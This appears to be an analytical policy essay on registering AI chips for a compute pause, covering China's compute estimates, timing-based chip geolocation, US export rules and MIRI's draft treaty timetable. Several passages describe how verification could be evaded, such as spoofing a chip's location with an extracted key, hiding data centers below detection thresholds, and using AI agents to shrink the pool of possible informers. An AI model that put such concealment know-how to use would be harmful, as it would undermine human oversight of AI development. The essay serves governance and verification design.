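ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that China can use, in two articles whose authors compared notes only after finishing. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*:

| Source of the compute | Median, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
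| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used over the internet | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

The largest entry is also one of the least certain. It includes a data center in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with Oracle; rented compute in America and Europe; and a multiplier for whatever Zakaria had not found. The estimate of legal purchases is much more certain because the sellers are public companies. Zakaria did not subtract chips that had burned out.

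In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino worked from demand instead. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000. For training, he started from the chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, added 50 percent for likely underreporting, and scaled the estimate to about 298 million H100e-hours a year for all Chinese developers. If each chip works 2,336 hours a year, training requires another 128,000 H100e.

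The sum is about 558,000 H100e. To estimate China's whole stock, Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of it is working at any moment, since many chips are in transit, newly installed or waiting for a job. Dividing by 20 percent gives 2.8 million H100e. Assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million.

The two articles' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because their ranges are so wide that any demand figure between 1.9 and 4.8 million would have fit both. Corvino's 20 percent figure also describes purchased hardware, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is abroad. Much of that is rented, and customers have less reason to leave rented chips idle.

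In April 2026, China's industry ministry reported 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power, or 1.882 × 10²¹ operations per second. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compares this with the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, but the Top500 measures 64-bit calculations, while the ministry counts simpler ones that suit AI. By the Top500's standard, the ministry's total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops.

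Converting the official figure to H100e requires knowing how many bits each calculation uses. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so the ministry's total is about 950,000 H100e if it counted 8-bit operations and 1.9 million if it counted 16-bit ones. The 16-bit count is more likely, because the official figure is 8 to 16 times its 64-bit equivalent, and an H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit arithmetic but about 30 times as fast in 8-bit.

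If so, the counts agree fairly well on how much compute is inside China. Zakaria's total is 1.8 million H100e without the compute abroad. Epoch AI's estimates of legally acquired compute (roughly 1 million H100e) and smuggled compute add up to 1.7 million. A Chinese government speech, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, which would be 1.6 million H100e if measured in 16-bit arithmetic. But Zakaria took many of his figures from Epoch AI, and the official total may leave out some smuggled chips or include hardware that the others do not count.

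These totals don't show how many entries a register would need. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export controls. They count as only 224,000 H100e, yet one H20 may outperform an H100 at running finished models. An international register would also have to list the chips in Johor by location to avoid counting them in both Malaysia's total and China's.

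### Checking a chip's location by timing

After a sale, a chip can help prove where it is by answering messages from servers at known locations. A server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and replies to several servers narrow its location to the area where all the circles overlap.

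For example, Johor is next to Singapore and roughly 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A signal from Singapore would need at least 20 milliseconds to travel to Hainan and back by fiber. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is less than 500 kilometers away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route could have delayed it. Inspectors should allow some margin, since radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fiber.

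This is often precise enough to identify a country or region, but not a building. It works poorly near borders. For example, Shenzhen and Hong Kong are so close that travel times differ by a fraction of a millisecond, less than ordinary network delays.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Its weak point is the secret key. Anyone who extracts it could, for example, put it in a device in Singapore that answers while the real chip runs in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that today's chips are probably not secure enough to withstand the most capable states, and that better ones will take at least two years. A separate secure processor inside a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips, but installers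 would have to find those chips first.

Chips that are switched off during a pause cannot respond to location checks. A missing response does not show whether a chip is idle as required, broken, or running in secret with its network connection blocked. Location checks are therefore most useful before a pause, when they can fill in and correct the register. During the pause, inspectors would have to visit the site or leave a low-power device running to respond to checks in place of the idle chips.

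### US law and Nvidia's software in late 2026

The main US bill on tracing chips is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Congressional leaders want to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The measure has a good chance because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it was not yet law in early December.

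The committee's version would let Commerce accept periodic audits instead of timing signals, and would give it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so owners could prepare for them. The same weakness would undermine a register for a pause.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

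In December 2025, Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors chips across data centers. The Decoder reported that it can infer which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional, so the software was of little use against smugglers. On November 30, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software to prove where their chips are.

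That closes part of the gap in the records, since smaller foreign cloud companies are among the owners outsiders know least about. It does not cover Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips, and the Chip Security Act would apply only to chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. A register of chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would still depend on what the owners report.

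## What would have to be registered, and how quickly

Serial numbers and sales records can show where a chip went, but officials first have to decide which chips to track. Buterin wants to exempt laptops and other consumer machines, but doesn't say at what size hardware counts as industrial. That threshold largely determines how long registration takes, because a threshold low enough to cover every serious cluster also covers tens of thousands of small ones.

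### Six places to draw the line

The GeForce RTX 5090, which Nvidia began selling in January 2025 as its top gaming card, is a good test case because it does the same arithmetic as an AI chip but is meant for home computers. It performs up to about 840 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.42 H100e. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and draws up to 575 watts.

| Line drawn by | What it catches | What it gets wrong | The RTX 5090 |
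|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Every chip on an official list | Misses new models until officials add them | Escapes in any number |
| Chip speed | Fast chips from any maker | Misses slower chips, even in huge clusters | Ranks above some data center chips |
| Memory | Chips that can hold large models | Includes some workstations and desktop computers | Falls below a line at 40 gigabytes |
| Cluster speed | Any chips, if enough are together | Misses a cluster split between sites | Counts toward the total |
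| Networking | Machines linked for large jobs | Misses sites that exchange data slowly | Depends on the computer around it |
| Power draw | Large sites, whatever their chips | Misses efficient chips and includes factories | Draws about twice the H100's power for the same speed |

Speed looks like the obvious measure, but it fails to separate gaming hardware from AI hardware. US export rules use a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

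TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 scores 15,840 and an RTX 5090, a gaming card, scores about 6,700. The A100 and H20 are data center chips but score lower than the gaming card, at about 5,000 and 2,400. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, so a register could hardly leave them out, yet any speed threshold low enough to include them would also include home computers. Nvidia halves the RTX 5090's speed for the higher-precision arithmetic that training usually needs, but even then the card is faster than an H20.

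A memory threshold works better. Setting it at 40 gigabytes would exclude the RTX 5090 and include the H100, the A100 and the H20. It would also include Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same processor design as the RTX 5090 but 96 gigabytes of memory, and some Apple desktop computers with far slower chips. Adding a minimum speed would exclude the Apple computers.

BIS, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, agreed in January 2026 to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits, and so does the gaming card. These speed and bandwidth limits separate fast data center chips from still faster ones, so they don't help a registry cover data center chips while sparing homes.

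A list of named chip models would exempt all home users, but it would also exempt a warehouse holding a thousand RTX 5090s. Manufacturers can also design new chips to fit the rules, as Nvidia did with the H20. A limit on a cluster's total computing speed avoids these problems because it applies whichever chips are used. It is hard to decide what counts as one cluster, but a limit on networking speed helps, since chips can work efficiently on one large job only if they exchange data quickly. Power draw is more useful for finding sites than for deciding which must register, because new chips do more computation per watt than old ones.

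For a pause, I would combine two of these lines. Manufacturers and owners would report every data center chip by serial number, since the packaging plants already count those chips. Gaming cards would go on the register only when someone gathered enough to make a large cluster.

### The American line of 2023

The United States tried a reporting threshold based on cluster speed in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It required the Commerce Department to make owners of large clusters report each cluster's location and computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order applied to clusters in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second.

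The order did not specify the numerical precision of an operation, so the threshold is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about 100,000 in 16-bit. Few clusters, if any, were that large in October 2023, but the same threshold would cover many more today. In the two middle cases of the earlier power-law model of site sizes, the 8-bit version would cover about 140 to 150 sites, with roughly 64 to 74 percent of the world's compute. That is a large share for so few sites, but too little for a 90 percent cut.

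The order is also the closest thing to a trial of how fast such reporting can start. Within 88 days, Commerce had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, but it took 317 days to propose a general rule in the Federal Register (2024). Under that rule, owners would have reported every quarter until they no longer met the criteria and had filed seven reports without changes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

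### MIRI's limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold about 3,000 times lower. It defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100e that are in one place, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building qualify, as does a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack. The networking limit is above the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so people who each own a few chips don't form a covered cluster just by being online.

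The definition covers gaming cards. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others, so they include any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s exceed 16 H100e, and a large gaming café or an animation studio could own that many. Scher and colleagues expect the rule to affect few individuals because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, but 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000 at the launch price of about $2,000 each, not counting the computers to hold them. The treaty would have governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales above 1 H100e, but a buyer could stay below that by purchasing two cards at a time.

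The treaty also limits training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans training runs.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report their code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval.

The size limit helps enforce the training limits by slowing training on clusters that need no declaration. The largest such cluster, 16 H100s at an effective 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training requires approval. It would have to run every chip for about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which training is banned.

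The registration threshold matches the training limit less closely for models that already exist. The treaty bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP, an amount 16 H100s can perform in 73 days. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using the ones developers have published. During a one-year pause, the owner of an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could finish five runs of the banned size on one of these published models.

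The treaty could apparently double its limit of 16 H100s and still keep small clusters half a century behind. The largest known training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years. Even if better methods cut the work tenfold, 32 H100s would need 50 years. If training used 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, the treaty could allow 64 H100s.

This objection assumes that danger begins with the largest models, whereas Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. They argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. They also want a margin for better methods. If methods improve threefold each year, the tenfold gain in the objection would take about two years, not fifty. In two years, 64 H100s could perform 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3,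 a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025.

I find the reply convincing for a halt that may last decades, but much less relevant to a temporary cut in total compute. A 90 percent cut probably requires registering sites down to a threshold between 700 and 5,000 H100e. Lowering the threshold to 16 H100e would multiply the number of entries by about 14 to 30. Scher and colleagues call a cluster of 100,000 chips easy to find and one of 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce, though they would consider 8 if 16 proved too high.

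### MIRI's timetable

An appendix to the treaty sets out when governments should have found clusters of each size. The table lists the methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory.

| Clusters above | Deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 28 hours | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite images |
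| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days | Mandatory reports, inspections, interviews, compensation, sting operations, black market monitoring |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years | Mandatory reports, compensation, sting operations, black market monitoring |

As clusters get smaller, finding them depends less on surveying sites and more on questioning people. A site with 10,000 H100s draws at least 7 megawatts and usually has a substation visible to satellites. Electricity records help too, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data center. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, satellites are only somewhat useful, so investigators would question server vendors, salespeople and the technicians who build and maintain data centers.

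At 100 H100e, a cluster fits in a server room, and sales records become less reliable. Governments could offer to buy the chips, or to house them in a monitored data center with subsidized electricity, where the owner could keep using them over the internet. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them. If owners refuse, police could pose as buyers or sellers. A single H100 would never have to be registered.

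Each deadline falls close to the moment when the smallest cluster in its group could finish a banned run, so larger clusters in the group could finish one before they had to be registered. A cluster of just under 10,000 H100e need not be registered until day 10, by which time it could have performed about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One of just under 1,000 could do the same by day 100, and one of just under 100 could do about 6 × 10²⁴ by the end of year 2. Even if governments met every deadline, someone could train a model with two to three times DeepSeek-V3's training compute before inspectors arrived.

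The treaty's main text is stricter than the appendix. It gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster, move it into a declared facility, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. The appendix has a similar timeline for reporting, with owners expected to have reported all their covered clusters by day 100, but it allows the search for unreported clusters of 16 to 100 H100e to continue for two years.

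The first deadlines also assume that much of the work is done beforehand. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the treaty takes effect, focusing mostly on those above 10,000. On day 1, inspectors would therefore arrive at sites they already know. A government that began its search on day 1 would start from company reports and whatever its intelligence agencies had collected. Scher and colleagues think it could still locate the large data centers within days or weeks.

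### The timetable in a one-to-two-year pause

In a graph by Scher and colleagues, most chips are registered early, but most clusters are registered later. They assumed that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the same power law as in the earlier model of site sizes, and fitted it to Pilz and colleagues' dataset. That dataset probably makes compute look more concentrated than it is, so the real curve could rise considerably more slowly.

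The next table applies the site-size model to the timetable, treating each site as one cluster. The third and fourth columns use the model's two middle cases, and the last column uses the case with the most compute in small sites.

| Deadline | Clusters above | Clusters found | Share of world compute | Share if small sites hold more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 H100e | 430 to 460 | 78 to 87% | 63% |
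| Day 10 | 1,000 H100e | 1,800 to 2,400 | 89 to 95% | 77% |
| Day 100 | 100 H100e | 7,000 to 12,000 | 94 to 98% | 85% |
| Year 2 | 16 H100e | 21,000 to 43,000 | 97 to 99% | 90% |

To cut running compute by 90 percent, governments would have to register about 95 percent of all compute, assuming 95 percent of registered compute goes idle. In the middle cases, they would register that much between day 10 and shortly after day 100. The later date would use up more than a quarter of a one-year pause, or about a seventh of a two-year one. Running compute would start falling before then. If every owner found on day 1 complied at once, it would drop by a factor of about 4.5 to 7.

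Searching for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e would involve another 14,000 to 31,000 clusters but raise coverage by only one to two and a half percentage points. A one-year pause would end with the search half finished. An authority aiming for a 90 percent cut could skip this stage and assign its inspectors to owners who had not complied.

The timetable is too slow for a 99 percent cut, which requires about 99.5 percent of compute to be on the register. Coverage doesn't reach that level even in year 2, when a two-year pause is ending. If small sites hold as much compute as assumed in the last column, a 90 percent cut isn't achievable either.

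A pause is easier than MIRI's plan in one respect, because the chips could stay where they are, with the power off and a seal on the door. MIRI's plan involves moving small clusters into monitored buildings, which takes time, and Scher and colleagues note that governments might first have to build more space for them.

### How quickly other registers filled

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave each member 30 days after joining to declare its weapons and the chemical plants it covered. Many members were late. The United States, which joined in April 1997, declared its military stockpile promptly. But Congress did not pass the law binding private companies until October 1998, the Commerce Department needed another year to write the regulations, and chemical companies filed their first declarations in 2000. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law as a precedent for making industry comply with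 a treaty. The delay also suggests that a 120-day deadline would have little effect unless the national laws were ready first.

Governments can lose track of what they own even when they aren't trying to hide it. In 2002, Albania found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in an old bunker, years after it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Nuclear treaties have a better record, partly because they cover fewer objects, which are also easier to recognize. Under the START I treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Under MIRI's timetable, inspectors would go to more than 400 sites on the first day, and about 2,000 sites would be under monitoring by day 10. That is nearly three times the 700 or so nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors.

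New Zealand's gun buyback may be a closer parallel for small clusters. After the Christchurch shootings in 2019, the government banned most semi-automatic weapons and paid owners to hand them in. It collected around 60,000 in about six months. The country had no register of most of these guns, and estimates of the original number ranged from about 55,000 to well over 150,000, so the government might have collected nearly all of them or fewer than half. An authority that bought up small AI clusters would be equally unsure what share it had collected unless it had the chipmakers' sales records.

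AI compute resembles both the American weapons and the American chemical plants. The five hyperscalers keep inventories and could probably report their 71 percent of the world's compute within days of an order. Thousands of others own the rest, and many would first have to learn that the rule applied to them. I therefore expect that a register would reach 70 or 80 percent quickly and then slow down, just below the coverage that a 90 percent cut requires.

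### Reporting duties in late 2026

No government has published a register of the AI chips on its territory. The closest thing to an international register is the paperwork from US export controls, which expanded under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

Until then the United States controlled where companies shipped chips but not who used them over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that suppliers would have needed a license to ship to it in China.

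The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two parts that would help with a register. The first requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100e. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies to the combined total of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one customer's work among them. Data centers must check who owns their customers, and if a site takes on such a customer later, the operator needs a license then.

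Sites that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or risk losing access to future chips. Their applications could reveal the location of much of the roughly one million H100e of Chinese-used compute that ChinaTalk counted abroad. They will not reveal all of it, because the rule exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies run. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements could be challenged, so some operators may contest the requirement instead of applying.

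The second part requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Either way, BIS gets a record of new shipments to the five countries. Those records would help with sites such as DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, whose chips have no publicly known owner, but only for chips that arrive after the rule takes effect.

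The rule also shows how fast a government can impose such a duty. BIS filed it on November 16, and it was in force three days later. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce made it an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual notice and comment period. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change the rule. Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law, so it would need another authority to demand reports on chips that never leave the country.

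The largest gap in export records is in the United States and China, which together had about 90 percent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. The records can't fully document either country's share because they leave out chips that stay in the United States, chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market, and smuggled chips. Export records might eventually cover much of the remaining 10 percent, a share that has probably grown since the dataset was compiled. But a license only shows where a supplier intended to send chips, so somebody still has to check that they arrived and stayed there.

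Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year. That is enough to power several hundred H100s, so the threshold is low enough for a pause, but operators do not have to report what chips they have. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The notification identifies the model and its developer, but not where the chips are.

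The American limit of 760 H100e is near the bottom of the range that a 90 percent cut probably requires. Extending it to a duty to report every US cluster of that size or larger would register most of the world's compute without a treaty. The 2024 proposal already specified how often companies would file.

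## How much hidden compute would be enough to keep going

A 90 percent cut can succeed even if the register misses 5 percent of the world's compute. With an extrapolated global stock of 50 million H100e, that is 2.5 million H100e, about 1.4 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It would do little harm spread across thousands of small owners, but it would be dangerous if one state or company secretly gathered part of it and kept going after everyone else had stopped.

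How much compute the project would need depends on its goal. Its goal might be to repeat a training run that leading companies have already done, build a better model than any that exists, or run AI agents as a research staff.

### Repeating a frontier training run

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

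At an effective 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 performs about 3.2 × 10²² operations in a year, so about 3,200 of them would reach 10²⁶ in that time. Real training is often slower, because chips wait for each other and much of the work needs slower 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of the assumed speed, reaching 10²⁶ in a year takes about 8,000 chips. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so 80,000 at that speed would finish in about five weeks.

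These amounts equal 0.5 to 1.2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100e, could have supplied this much compute with less than half a percent of its chips.

The largest known training runs of 2025 took about five times as much compute, or the output of 16,000 to 40,000 chips running for a year. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 20,000 H100s running nonstop for two years.

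Parshall chose two years because a longer run would achieve less. A project with a fixed end date can start early with today's methods or start later with better ones. If hardware, methods and spending improve at a combined rate of g per year, a run lasting T years achieves an amount proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. For a world under a treaty like MIRI's, Parshall assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in hardware value, 50 percent in methods and 3 percent in spending, which gives a combined rate of 0.49 and a best length of about two years.

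Buterin's proposed pause would not ban research. If methods kept improving threefold a year and the hidden project could not add chips, the best length for a training run would be about 11 months. Inspectors would then have less time to find the site before the project produced something useful.

### Going beyond the best existing model

Before the final training run for a new model, researchers test designs, data and training methods in many smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to this work, and sees the same pattern at other AI companies.

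In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Its total grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) over the year. If growth was steady, the average was about 900,000 H100e, of which research and training had about 450,000. A final training run the size of the largest known one of 2025 would have used only 4 to 9 percent of the research and training share.

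A secret project as large as OpenAI's research in 2025 would therefore need perhaps 450,000 H100e, which is 56 to 140 times the amount needed to repeat a 10²⁶ run. That is two-thirds of the compute that smugglers probably brought into China, and those chips went to many buyers. Chips with that much compute would also be very conspicuous in one place, because they would draw 360 to 570 megawatts before cooling, at the ratios of power to compute that Epoch AI gives for four of the largest known sites. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, one of those four, draws 636 megawatts.

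Copying published or stolen methods takes less compute than inventing them, though, because a project could skip the failed experiments behind them. It could also spread work that OpenAI did in one year over several years, unless someone else was still advancing.

This last condition separates Buterin's plan from the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 but supervised projects keep working in the open. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 as much compute as the open projects. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, write that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Under a 90 percent cut, the open projects would mostly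 have stopped, so a hidden one could take the lead even at a much slower pace.

Rodriguez and Cox also estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that owners could declare. That looks high, since sites above 1,000 H100e hold 89 to 95 percent in the middle cases of the earlier power-law model. Even if they are right, the remaining 1 percent of 50 million H100e is 500,000. What protects the pause is that those chips are scattered, and an owner with a few hundred can't do much alone.

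### Running AI researchers in secret

If AI agents can do research themselves, a project might need neither a large training run nor many people. The largest open-weight models fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so 10,000 H100s could hold 625 copies. Each copy can run several agents at once. If each ran ten, which is only a guess, the project would have 6,250 agents working around the clock, five times the number of people Google DeepMind credited for Gemini.

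Those agents would still need chips for their experiments. If the project set aside 5,000 of its 10,000 chips for this, the rest could run about 3,100 agents. Those 5,000 chips are around 1 percent of what OpenAI's researchers had in 2025. Whether a site of this size is dangerous therefore depends on whether AI research is limited by ideas or by experiments. The site may have plenty of chips if a few clever experiments can replace many routine ones, but if progress comes mainly from trying things at large scale, the agents would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

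*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* states that AI research requires relatively few chips, which is the more worrying view for inspectors. It also says such research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. A nuclear program needs ore, chemical plants, and reactors or enrichment halls.

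### What sites of different sizes give away

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that known methods can detect most data centers of about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They think searchers can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

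The table shows their judgments and the time each site would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the two speeds used above. The power figures use Parshall's estimate of about 1.6 kilowatts per H100, including cooling.

| Hidden site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 0.16 MW | 32 to 79 years | Poor, since it resembles ordinary buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.6 MW | 3 to 8 years | Much lower than for 10,000 |
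| 10,000 H100e | 16 MW | 4 to 10 months | Good without concealment, uncertain with it |
| 100,000 H100e | 160 MW | 12 to 29 days | High, but not certain |

The 10,000-chip site is the most troublesome for a pause of one or two years because it is large enough to finish the run in time and small enough that searchers might miss it. A 1,000-chip site would be harder to find but couldn't finish alone before the pause ended, though a group of them might if they could train together. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a 100,000-chip site, but only a few weeks to do so before it finished the run.

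Heat is the main reason for the change at around 10,000 chips, because a site of that size needs cooling equipment that is unusual on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the chips could fit in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip site fits entirely in a 12-meter container.

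Koopmanschap and Barten take their threshold for satellite detection from an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is thin evidence, and they acknowledge that it is a single study based on open sources and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can narrow the search further. Parshall's 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes, and take up more than 5,000 square meters with their cooling. A load that large would stand out almost anywhere, but it might not at an industrial site that uses at least five times as much. Parshall counts around fifty such sites in the United States. If inspectors went through those fifty in random order, they would have to visit 48 to be 95 percent sure of finding a single hidden project,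 which would take several teams a few weeks. With 10,000 candidates, the same certainty would take 9,500 visits.

Those odds apply to a government searching its own territory. Parshall is mainly concerned with well-funded private groups, whose electricity companies have no reason to help them hide. If a state runs the project, it may give foreign inspectors false electricity records or none, and the inspectors would then have to rely on satellites and spies.

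Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. This matters less in a pause than under rules that allow some kinds of work, because during a pause a site running without permission is a violation no matter who uses it.

Deciding how much certainty is enough is partly a political question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept rather than on a calculation of the odds. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

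### Chips, staff and informers

Sales records can help estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten note that about 20.2 million AI chips have been made, and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is probably too high, since it assumes that someone has gathered all the missing chips.

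A government could get around this limit, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China, but not to particular companies, and a dishonest declaration could leave some of them out. Inspectors would at least know that the chips existed and could ask to see them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests also watching purchases of other data center equipment and searching declared sites for unlisted chips.

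The people working on a secret project could also report it. Baker and colleagues count 529 contributors to Meta's Llama 3, 222 of them in the core team, and 287 to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors. These lists probably leave out construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers, who could report a secret site too.

Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5 percent chance per year of telling an outsider. The rate is invented, but it shows how much the number of people matters:

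chance that somebody tells = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The chance in the first year is 76 percent with 287 people, 35 percent with 85, and under 10 percent with 20. If AI agents replaced most of the staff, a project's chance could fall from 76 percent toward 10 percent.

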